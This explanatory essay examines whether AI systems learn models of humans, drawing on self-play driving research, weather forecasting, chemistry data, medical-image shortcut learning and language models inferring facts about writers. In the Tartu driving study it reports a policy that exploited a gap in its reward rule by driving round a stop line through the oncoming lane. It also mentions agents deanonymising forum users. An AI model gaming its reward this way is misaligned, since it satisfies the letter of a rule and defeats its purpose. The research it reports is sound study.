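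The designers also varied the drivers. They gave each one a random size, from roughly a pedestrian's to a large vehicle's, and random weights on most of the rewards, so some drove cautiously, others ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. They also added faults based on what they knew about people. Up to 5% of the drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, as inattentive people do, and up to 10% sometimes braked for no reason. The policy had no information about which kind of driver it was facing, so it had to learn to cope with all of them, like the *Overcooked* agents that trained with varied partners.

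The researchers capped red lights in training at 10 seconds, because a policy trained to weight early rewards more than late ones may learn to run a red light if the wait is long enough.

Small gaps in such rules can have odd results. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar but much smaller policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on real roads. Their simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the car's own lane, so the policy sometimes drove round it through the oncoming lane. A person would know that the line stands for a rule about the whole junction.

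### Adding half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky added a little human data instead of writing more rules. They trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving, then ran self-play with a small penalty for departing from what this network would do. Apart from the penalty, the only reward was one point for reaching the destination. Diplodocus had used the same kind of penalty in Diplomacy.

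The researchers tested the agents by putting one simulated car among vehicles that replayed recorded human journeys. The car collided in 27% of 10,000 unfamiliar scenes after pure self-play, and in 15% after training with the human penalty. Both rates would be unacceptable on real roads. Among copies of themselves, the same agents collided only 9% and 6% of the time, so a large share of the collisions came from meeting drivers unlike themselves.

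*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 2024 method's imitation of 30 minutes of driving with a much stronger model of human traffic, trained on a large dataset. Its policy scored 0.741 for realism on a version of the Sim Agents score, compared with 0.716 for the 2024 method and 0.710 for pure self-play. Its paths differed from the recorded human paths by 4.1 metres on average, compared with 12.7 metres for pure self-play.

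Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, again used half an hour of human data but far more self-play, about 63 years of simulated driving. They separately counted the collisions that were the policy's fault.

| Result in unfamiliar scenes | Pure self-play | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions among replayed human traffic | 2.1% | 0.7% |
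| Leaving the road among replayed human traffic | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Collisions among copies of itself | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Human data also made collisions milder. Without it, 23% of at-fault collisions were at impact speeds above 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises sharply, compared with 2% for policies with human data. Adding more human data hardly helped, since the at-fault rate was 0.6% with three hours and 0.8% with thirty. A system trained only to imitate people on 52 days of driving had an at-fault rate of 1.6%.

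The amount of practice seems to have mattered even more than human data. With pure self-play, the rate of collisions of any kind was 27% in the 2024 test and 2.7% in the 2026 test, after more than a hundred times as much training. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different simulators and controlled different cars, but it suggests that much of the original gap came from too little practice.

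It is also unclear whether the human data helped by teaching the policy about people. Collisions also fell when the policy drove only among copies of itself, with no people to predict. Policies trained with human data took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for pure self-play. They kept longer following distances and gave way more often. Driving more slowly and leaving more room reduces collisions with almost anything, so some of the benefit probably came from ordinary caution that the policy learned from humans.

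Another result suggests that information about particular drivers has some value. Agents trained against the human replays had at-fault collision rates of 0.2% to 0.3% when driving among those replays, but did worse among copies of themselves. Still, replays are a poor substitute for people because they cannot react. A replayed car may hit the back of a stopped one, and it will never slow down to let anyone in, so the creeping manoeuvre at the left turn would gain nothing in such a test.

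Developers seem to expect to train with both self-play and human data. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports strong results for policies that drive from camera images and never learned from human driving paths, but predicts that the most capable policies on real roads will combine the two. PlusAI (2026), a driverless-truck company, describes its self-play as "anchored in real miles" and says a separate safety layer checks each path before the truck follows it.

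### A model of people or a model of traffic

Gigaflow's policy responds to what others do. In one test it turned left when an oncoming car yielded and waited when the car kept coming. In other tests it moved away from a car that was cutting in and overtook one that had stopped unexpectedly. But its network has no memory, so it has to respond to each situation based on current positions and speeds. Unlike Waymo's forecasting model, it cannot detect that a driver has been hesitating for the past five seconds.

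The policy has probably learned something closer to a model of agents in general than a model of people, where an agent is anything that travels to a destination while avoiding collisions. Such an agent slows before a sharp turn, avoids obstacles and doesn't usually pull out in front of a lorry. People mostly drive this way, which may be why the policy copes so well. But nearly all of what it has learned would apply equally well to machines, as AlphaZero's knowledge of good moves does.

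The Tartu experiments show how the two kinds of model can differ. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The same policy drove both cars, and they never crashed. But in 59% of the scenes, the car on the main road gave way when the law required the other car to. Hiding the line that marks who should give way changed the result in only one scene. The policy was not rewarded for obeying these lines and had learned some other way to settle who went first. Two copies of the policy can avoid collisions this way, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait.

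The policy treated pedestrians similarly. When someone was waiting at a crossing, it stopped for them 39% of the time. When someone was already walking across, it usually avoided them, but in 71% of cases it did so by driving behind them, and in 15% it cut across in front. Driving close behind a pedestrian avoids a collision as long as they keep walking. A real person might step back in alarm, but these simulated pedestrians never did because they followed fixed paths.

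Gigaflow's pedestrians can react, but they are not much like people either. *SHRED* (2026) points out that they move and choose destinations by the same rules as the vehicles. *SHRED* instead gives pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles different ways of moving, rewards and destinations, still without using recordings of people. This could produce more convincing pedestrians, though again the designers have to know what pedestrians are like.

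Cornelisse and Vinitsky also mention that cars that have practised only with copies of themselves may drive closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow. A policy could learn to leave more room if its simulated neighbours reacted slowly, but nothing in self-play favours the particular delay that people have.

### Police officers and school buses

Self-driving cars have recently had trouble on real roads with behaviour that a general model of traffic leaves out. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on a freeway while officers cleared debris. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a driverless Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, and the officers closed the gap. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*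 that California regulators banned Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways that month after several incidents.

Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for a software update. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, attributes the recall to cars entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had already issued a separate recall in December 2025 because its cars could pass a school bus with flashing red lights after first slowing or stopping for it. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that American regulators are now investigating whether the school bus update worked, since most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it.

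In several of these cases, the car stopped or slowed and then moved on too soon. A car that only avoids collisions has reason to stop when something is in the way and to go once the road ahead is clear. It has reason to wait on a clear road only if it has information about what the officer's raised hand means, or about children who may run out from behind the bus. In Gigaflow, no road user ever wants another to wait on a clear road for reasons like these.

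It isn't clear from the public reports which part of Waymo's system failed. The cameras may have missed a hand signal, or the planner may have given it too little weight. Thousands of these cars carry passengers without a driver, so whatever model of humans they have is enough for most of their work. But Waymo has far more human driving data than any of the self-play researchers used, and its cars still had trouble with these situations, which are probably too rare for ordinary training to teach reliably. A system can score well on average without learning what a police roadblock is for, just as a courier can ignore an inspector who stops it on one trip in a hundred.

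## Weather, chemistry and medical scans: human traces in scientific data

A self-driving car has to deal with people on the road, but a system that predicts rainfall or the outcome of a chemical reaction deals only with nature. Such systems are a hard test for the premise that people matter in almost every real environment. People have very little effect on next week's wind, but they greatly affect what a network can learn from a hospital's X-rays.

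### How much of the planet people have altered

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, estimated in 2019 that human use directly affects more than 70% of ice-free land. Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, totalled the weight of the solid objects that people have made and still use, most of it concrete and gravel. The total, about 1.1 trillion tonnes, overtook the dry weight of all living things in about 2020, give or take six years. In 1900 it was 3% of that weight. Including the water in living things moves the crossover to about 2037, while adding demolished and discarded objects to the human-made total instead moves it to about 2013.

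These figures are little help in judging whether a forecaster of nature needs a model of humans. People may have farmed the whole valley above a river dam, for example, but tomorrow's water level there depends mainly on rain and melting snow. Below the dam, it depends on when the operators open the gates. The dam is a tiny part of the altered land, but only there would knowing people's plans improve the forecast much.

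Weight can also understate human influence. Elhacham and colleagues' total leaves out gases, but people have added roughly a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, which is about the weight of everything they have built. This carbon dioxide affects the climate far more than the gravel under roads does.

### Ten days of weather

An AI weather model takes in a snapshot of the atmosphere and predicts the next one. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, uses two snapshots taken six hours apart. Each gives the temperature, wind, humidity and other physical quantities at points about 28 km apart and at 37 heights. GraphCast predicts the atmosphere six hours later, then treats that prediction as the newest snapshot and repeats the process. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast. GraphCast learned from 39 years of weather data that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather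 Forecasts had reconstructed from observations.

GraphCast beat the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time. GenCast, a 2024 successor that produces a range of possible forecasts, beat the Centre's own range of forecasts on 97% of 1,320 such combinations, up to 15 days ahead. In February 2025 the Centre began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one. That November, Google reported that WeatherNext 2 improved on its predecessor for 99.9% of combinations of variable and lead time.

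GraphCast reached this level without direct information about people. Its inputs include the time of day and year but not the day of the week, so no input labels a day as a workday or a weekend.

People affect the weather. Cities hold heat, for instance, and irrigation makes the air over fields more humid. But the snapshot of the present atmosphere already includes these effects, so by Everitt and colleagues' condition, a forecaster that has that snapshot gains almost nothing from learning what people did last week.

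The snapshot does not include what people do during the ten days, but this hardly affects the forecast. Emissions raise the concentration of carbon dioxide by about 2.5 parts per million a year, so ten days add less than 0.1 to a level above 420. Human behaviour matters more in forecasts of air pollution, because exhaust fumes follow rush hours and the working week. A simple behavioural model, such as a table of traffic for each hour and weekday, would help predict the air quality on a busy street.

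People also make the observations. Many airliners measure wind and temperature as they fly and send the readings to forecasters. When airlines grounded their planes in March 2020, the number of these reports that the European Centre received over Europe fell by 65% in three weeks. In an earlier test, the Centre had removed all aircraft data, which made its short-range forecasts of wind and temperature at cruising height up to 15% worse. But its scientists found it hard to see any significant loss of overall forecast skill in 2020, partly because satellites supply so much of the data.

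The forecasts therefore depend on human activity, but this gives the forecasting system little reason to predict that activity, because its input already includes the reports that have arrived. Predicting how many reports will arrive next week would require information about flight schedules and perhaps pandemics, but the wind over the Atlantic doesn't depend on either.

Over decades, people's choices become one of the main influences on the atmosphere. The IPCC's 2021 report gave best estimates of warming by the end of the century that ranged from 1.4°C to 4.4°C, depending on future emissions. A climate model doesn't have to model people, because researchers usually give it an emissions scenario and use it to calculate the effects. A system that had to forecast the actual temperature in 2100 would have to judge for itself which scenario was likely.

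### Reactions that chemists choose

Chemists choose which experiments to run before a system has any results to learn from. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) studied these choices for a family of crystals that chemists grow in hot water from metal oxides and organic molecules called amines. A database of published crystals contained 5,010 of these structures, made with 415 amines, and 17% of the amines appeared in 79% of the structures. Unpublished notebooks from the researchers' own laboratory recorded 557 attempts by three students over three years. The students ran almost every reaction at a pH of 8, following an earlier published recipe.

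Jia and colleagues found no evidence that popular amines work better than others. They ran 548 reactions with randomly chosen acidity and quantities, about ten for each of 55 amines. They got at least one good crystal from 17 of the 27 popular amines and from 21 of the 28 others.

They then trained some models on reactions that people had chosen and others on the random reactions. Both datasets covered the same 37 amines. They had the models predict the results of 110 new random reactions with 11 amines that were in neither dataset. The scores in the table include the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

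| | Trained on chemists' choices | Trained on random reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions in training | 467 | 370 |
| Correct predictions | 69% | 79% |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Share of successful reactions identified | 46% | 85% |

Always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time, and the model trained on chemists' choices did only slightly better. The two models disagreed about 23 reactions. The model trained on chemists' choices predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 succeeded.

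The test reactions were random, which favoured the model trained on random reactions. That is fair for someone exploring new chemistry, but a model trained on human choices might do relatively better on the reactions that chemists go on to try. A further 100 experiments had mixed results. For two amines, each model predicted some successes that the other did not, and the model trained on chemists' choices was right in 16 of 20 cases, compared with 12 for the other. For six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions predicted successes that the other did not, and at least one of those predictions was correct for each amine.

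So people can influence a system's data without leading the system to model them. The chemists' habits left gaps in what a model could learn about chemistry from their data. But the task didn't reward a model for learning those habits, because a reaction's outcome depends on what is in the mixture, not on why the chemist put it there.

Much the same is probably true of AlphaFold, the protein program that Shah gave as an example of strong science with little human modelling. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures, which also reflects people's habits. Jia and colleagues mention that 36% of its entries report using an additive called polyethylene glycol to make the protein crystallise, although the additive's true success rate is 59%. Habits like this affect which proteins end up in the collection. But knowing which additive a laboratory usually uses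 would hardly help to predict how a protein folds.

### Recognising who made a molecule

Chemists' intentions are more useful to a system when they are related to the answer it has to predict. A common task in drug research is to predict whether a molecule will act on a given protein. A team that has spent years trying to block a particular enzyme makes molecules it expects to work, often by varying ones that already do. If a system can recognise the team's style in a molecule, it can guess that the molecule acts on that enzyme.

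In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) linked entries in ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their measured effects, to the researchers who had published them. They then trained a classifier to pick which of 1,815 prolific researchers had published a molecule, given only its structure. The test molecules had different core skeletons from those in training. The classifier's first guess was right 27% of the time, and its top five guesses included a right answer 60% of the time. Guessing the most prolific researchers would have put a right answer in the top five only 0.15% of the time.

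A second model then predicted whether each molecule would act on a protein. It received the protein's name and the classifier's probabilities for the 1,815 authors, but no description of the molecule. Its AUC was 0.652, compared with 0.656 for a similar model that received the molecule's structure. Guessing would give 0.5, so the author probabilities gave about 97% of the improvement over guessing that the structure gave. For average precision, which gives more weight to the molecules a model ranks highest, the figure was about 83%.

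However, the 97% is better read as an upper limit on how much of the score in this test comes from knowing chemists' styles. The classifier calculated the probabilities from the structure, so they also describe the molecule. If a molecule looks a lot like the work of two particular laboratories and nothing like that of a third, we can infer a good deal about its shape. Blevins and Quigley checked this and found that simple models could recover many structural features from the probabilities, with a typical AUC of about 0.9. The model that received the structure was also fairly weak, so a stronger one might get much more from the chemistry.

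Blevins and Quigley recommend testing models on molecules from authors absent from the training data. If a model relies on recognising laboratories, its score should fall sharply. Without this test, a model's good score on ChEMBL could come from either recognising laboratories or learning chemistry.

The author classifier is clearly a behavioural model, since it predicts which people would make a given molecule without any information about why. But the researchers built it for that purpose, and their experiment does not settle whether an ordinary model trained to predict a molecule's effects forms anything similar. Clever Hans, the horse in their title, is a good comparison. He tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof, using small changes in his questioners' posture to tell when to stop. He did not need to understand arithmetic or what his questioners were thinking.

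### How a hospital gets into a diagnosis

The best-documented human traces in scientific data come from medical scans. Doctors decide who gets a scan, how urgently and on which machine, and these decisions are related to how ill the patient is.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was reported for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. The network trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. It could apparently raise its combined score by detecting which hospital an image came from. Ranking the patients by hospital alone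 gave an AUC of 0.861.

Another network identified which of these two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was a small metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, but most parts of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The way networks learn explains why they pick up such clues. For each image, training penalises the network by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct label. Anything that makes the correct label easier to guess reduces the penalty, whether it comes from the lungs or from the hospital's routine. Suppose that $z$ is what the lungs look like, $h$ is the hospital, and pneumonia looks the same everywhere. The best possible prediction then satisfies

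$$\frac{P(\text{pneumonia} \mid z,h)}{P(\text{healthy} \mid z,h)} = \frac{P(\text{pneumonia} \mid h)}{P(\text{healthy} \mid h)} \times \frac{P(z \mid \text{pneumonia})}{P(z \mid \text{healthy})}$$

where "healthy" means only that the patient has no pneumonia. If a certain shadow is five times as common in patients with pneumonia, it implies a 72% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a 6% chance at the NIH. Within this data, using the hospital is correct, and a network that ignored it would do worse in training.

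Zech and colleagues confirmed the effect with an experiment. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only the share of each hospital's patients who had pneumonia. They then tested the networks trained on these groups on new patients from the same two hospitals and from a third source, in Indiana.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
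|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on scans from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it tended to do on scans from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the pattern is what one would expect if the networks were relying on signs of which hospital a scan came from instead of signs of disease.

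The correlation the networks learned about hospitals contains almost no model of humans. "Images with this kind of marker usually show pneumonia" is a fact about a set of images, and it would be equally useful if illness rates differed between hospitals because of the local climate.

However, their labels recorded human judgement. At Mount Sinai, software labelled an image as pneumonia if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. A network that predicts these labels is predicting what a radiologist would write. On the loosest definition, this makes it a model of humans, although the lungs in the image could account for most of what it predicts about radiologists.

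In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) looked more closely at decisions about care, using 23,602 hip X-rays, about 3% of which showed a fracture. From the images, their models could identify the scanner almost perfectly and could predict to some extent whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79). The model that predicted fractures from the images had an AUC of 0.78, while one given only facts about how the hospital handled the case, and no image, had an AUC of 0.89.

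The researchers then tested the fracture model on groups in which patients with and without fractures were alike in other ways.

| How the two groups were alike | AUC of the fracture model |
|---|---|
| No matching | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these, and how the hospital handled the case | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the model did no better than guessing. It had apparently learned very little about broken bones, and had instead learned to recognise patients whom doctors were likely to send for an urgent scan.

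Networks don't have to rely on the care process, since a clear enough view of the fracture makes the doctor's suspicion redundant. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a hip-fracture model from another team, led by William Gale, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. They could match those patients on fewer variables, so the test was less strict, but a model that relied heavily on the care process would probably still have lost some accuracy.

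### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, which radiologists generally believed to be impossible. On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99.

Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out how the networks predicted race from medical scans. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached about 0.65. Hiding the brightest parts of the image, which include the bones, made little difference. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They also succeeded when all the training images came from a single hospital or type of machine. The researchers could not identify any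 image feature that explained the result.

Later studies suggest that the answer varies with the type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) found that networks predicted race from heart ultrasound only moderately well. When the training set had the same proportion of men among White patients as among others, the AUC for race was 0.57. As the researchers moved towards a training set in which every White patient was a man and everyone else was a woman, the network used sex as a proxy for race, and the AUC rose towards 0.84, the level at which a network could recognise sex.

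*An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that cropping heart MRI images tightly around the heart reduced the accuracy of race prediction almost to chance, so the useful clues lay mostly outside the heart. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes a method for finding differences between sets of medical images, attributes race prediction from chest X-rays largely to non-biological causes, such as how hospitals take the images. That explanation is harder to reconcile with Gichoya and colleagues' success at predicting race within single hospitals, and the cause of their result remains unsettled.

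Researchers trained these networks to recognise race, so a network trained only to find disease is a more relevant case. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, took networks trained to detect several conditions, froze what they had learned, and trained a new final layer to predict age, sex and race from it. The networks had encoded all three to a significant degree. Those that encoded more of this information also tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups.

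Other evidence suggests that training a network to detect disease does little to make it encode race. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, a network trained to predict race from breast X-rays had an AUC of 0.95. Features from networks first trained to measure breast density predicted race with AUCs of about 0.8, whether or not the training data included patients of different races. Similarly, *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that networks for a single chest disease encoded race about as much as a network trained on everyday photographs. Since the photograph network was never trained on X-rays, the disease training probably added little information about race.

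Finding information in a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. Researchers often test for use by deleting the information and checking whether diagnosis gets worse, but this test is ambiguous. Glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc at the back of the eye, so deleting everything related to age might also delete some signs of glaucoma.

*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) describes a way to test why removing information about age and sex reduces a model's accuracy. The method pairs each patient who has the disease with a healthy person of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that age and sex no longer help to predict the diagnosis. If removing the information still reduces accuracy, it overlaps with real signs of disease. If accuracy no longer falls, the model had been using age and sex as a shortcut.

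Sharma tested six image models on eye photographs and chest X-rays, in 12 combinations of model and disease. Deleting information about age and sex reduced the AUC in all 12, by between 0.008 and 0.09. When patients and healthy people were matched on age and sex, any remaining loss was too small for the test to detect (less than about 0.005). One collection was matched only on age because it was too small to match on sex too. The models were therefore using age and sex mainly as shortcuts. The people who assembled the small collection had created its shortcut by including healthy volunteers who were younger than the patients. The models could still detect glaucoma in the matched eyes, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80, so they had also learned about the disease.

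Knowing a person's age, sex and race is different from being able to predict what the person will do, want or judge. Self-reported race is a marginal case, since a network that predicts it is predicting an answer on a form. But none of these experiments suggests that a network represents the patient as someone who gives answers, or has any use for doing so. These results are examples of leakage, the mildest version of the claim, which can be very hard to see in scans.

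### Traces of a doctor's judgement

Medical systems come closest to modelling minds when they use a doctor's suspicions. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospital staff usually take blood early in the morning so that the results are ready when doctors visit the wards three or four hours later. A test at another hour often means that someone is worried. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study of laboratory tests associated with patients' deaths, which found that the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did for 68% of these tests.

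A blood test measures one substance, but a doctor's decision to order it in the middle of the night reflects everything the doctor has noticed, such as the patient's colour, breathing and confusion. A system with access only to laboratory records can use the timing of the test to draw on some of the doctor's judgement.

Researchers can also confuse the effects of medical staff's testing decisions with biology. They once attributed a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients to the body's internal clock. Later work showed that at least part of the rhythm arose because staff tested sicker patients more often.

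The timing is difficult to remove because it leaves traces elsewhere. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a system that fills in results for tests nobody ordered, so every patient has a complete set of 39. Even then, some information about which tests the doctors had ordered was still available to the part of the system that made predictions.

A system that has learned that tests at 3 a.m. often precede deaths has a thin model of humans. It holds information about when doctors are worried, although it need not represent doctors or worry. This is enough to predict deaths while the hospital's routine stays the same. If the hospital started taking everyone's blood at 3 a.m., the system would flag every patient on the ward as at risk. A system that represented why doctors order tests at night would no longer treat the hour as a sign of danger.

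Records from a single hospital with a fixed routine give a system no reason to learn the difference, because both kinds of model make the same predictions there. The system would have a reason if the records came from many hospitals with different routines. It might also have one if its job included advising doctors, who would then order tests partly because of what it had told them.

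## Language models: what predicting text teaches about its writers

A hospital's records contain traces of its staff, but they are mostly about patients' bodies. Text is the extreme case of data that carries traces of people, because people wrote nearly all of it. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, so if any predictors model people, language models should be among them.

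### What it is worth to know the writer

Suppose half of all restaurant reviewers are easy to please and half are hard to please. Whenever they give an opinion, the easy-to-please reviewers write "great" 90% of the time and "awful" 10%, and the hard-to-please reviewers do the reverse. As with the X-ray networks, training penalises a language model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is now the probability the model gave to the word that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is in bits.

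A predictor that treats all reviewers alike gives each word a probability of one half and pays 1 bit per opinion. A predictor that knows the reviewer's type pays on average

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

and so saves 0.53 bits per opinion. If one word in ten is an opinion of this kind, the saving is about 0.05 bits per word over the whole review.

Nobody tells a language model what type of person wrote a review, but the earlier opinions give it away.

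| Average penalty in bits | First opinion | Second | Third | After many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the type | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Infers the type from earlier opinions | 1 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Knows the type from the start | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

After a single "great", there is a 90% chance that the reviewer is easy to please, and so an 82% chance that the next opinion will also be "great". Compared with knowing the reviewer's type, having to infer it adds at most 1 bit to the total loss, however long the review, because 1 bit is enough to specify which of the two types the reviewer is. Ignoring the type adds 0.53 bits per opinion, or more than 10 bits over twenty opinions.

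Knowing the type of writer improves prediction only where different types would write different things. Both kinds of reviewer would finish "two plus two equals" with "four", so knowing which kind is writing doesn't help predict that word.

### Writers or word counts

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes how a writer's beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate something, which leads to words. A language model is trained only on the words, but representing the beliefs, desires and intentions that shaped them can help it predict text. Andreas claims that existing models sometimes infer a partial and approximate version of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these inferences then affect the text the models produce, much as a writer's own state would.

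On the rival view, a model needs only surface statistics about which words tend to appear together, and nothing about the people who wrote them. The restaurant example fits both views. If a review so far contains $g$ uses of "great" and $a$ of "awful", the odds that its writer is easy to please are $9^{\,g-a}$. A predictor therefore needs only the difference $g-a$, which could fairly be called either a word statistic or a very simple model of the reviewer.

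The views differ when many clues point to the same fact about a writer, and that fact affects many later words. Suppose 1,000 expressions suggest that a writer is Australian, and being Australian changes the probability of 1,000 others. Learning every pairing separately takes a million associations, while learning how each expression relates to being Australian takes only 2,000 and also works for pairs that never appeared together in training. Representing the writer therefore helps a model with limited memory, though this doesn't show that training finds the more compact solution.

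Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed everything in both, contradictions included. The articles carried no author labels. After Andreas trained a small network to predict the articles, a simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. That is about the highest accuracy possible, because if the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes everything will draw the first five statements from a single set one time in sixteen, and will then look the same as a consistent author. Andreas could also make the network write as one of the consistent types by starting it from the average internal state for that type, which worked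 89% of the time.

Alec Radford and colleagues found something similar with real reviews in a 2017 experiment that Andreas describes. They trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, predicting this with 92% accuracy. When they fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote praise or complaints.

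Models of that period also failed in ways that no consistent writer would. A version of GPT-3 wrote about someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then added that their mother had always made it for them in childhood. Andreas accordingly makes modest claims and does not credit the model as a whole with beliefs of its own. A recent post on the alignment blog of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes the stronger claim that continuing a story requires modelling the beliefs, intentions and desires of its characters and of its implied author.

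### What ordinary posts reveal

People reveal a lot about themselves without meaning to. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of this language models can pick up, using 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users. The researchers read each person's comments and recorded what they could work out about eight attributes. They then gave the comments to nine language models and asked for three guesses at each attribute.

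GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its first guesses were most accurate for sex (98%), place of birth (93%) and relationship status (92%), and least accurate for education (68%) and income (63%). In one example, a commuter complained about an intersection where they always got stuck waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4 guessed that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

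Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes places, names, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high for text with no place names in it. Accuracy fell most on the labels that the researchers had found easiest, from 85% to 44%, and less on those that had taken some reasoning, from 78% to 64%. Bigger models also did better. The smallest version of Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest 66%.

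The labels came from people who read the same comments and could also see which forum each was posted in, so these scores measure agreement with careful readers, not the truth about the writers. A more important limit is that Staab and colleagues asked for the attributes directly. A model could store the fact that hook turns are typical of Melbourne and use it only when someone asks where a writer lives. The experiment shows that predicting text teaches a model enough to make these inferences, but not that the model makes them without being asked.

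Newer systems can infer much more about writers when asked. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), GPT-4 agents inferred an average of 86 attributes for each Reddit user. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues gave an agent internet access and had it identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts on the forum Hacker News. It did so with high precision, matching work that would take a human investigator hours.

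### Reading a representation and altering it

Researchers look for what a model infers unasked in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a text. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from those numbers. Chen, Wu and colleagues report in *What Kind of User Are You?* that several openly available chatbots contain a "user model", a set of implicit inferences about the person they are talking to, which probes can read. In an earlier study, from 2024, the same group predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat with accuracies of 94% to 98%.

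Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, concluded that those probe scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. Garg trained a classifier on only short runs of words and characters from the same conversations, without any access to the chatbot, and it was right 92% to 98% of the time. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the attribute, so the words alone were enough to identify it.

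This is the best version of the surface-statistics view, but it is an objection to one particular test. Garg applied the same check to probes for whether a statement is true. When both methods were trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, the word-based classifier got 49%, no better than chance, while the probes got 97%. Models evidently compute some things that counting words misses. Tests on conversations that spell out the user's attributes can't show whether those attributes are among them.

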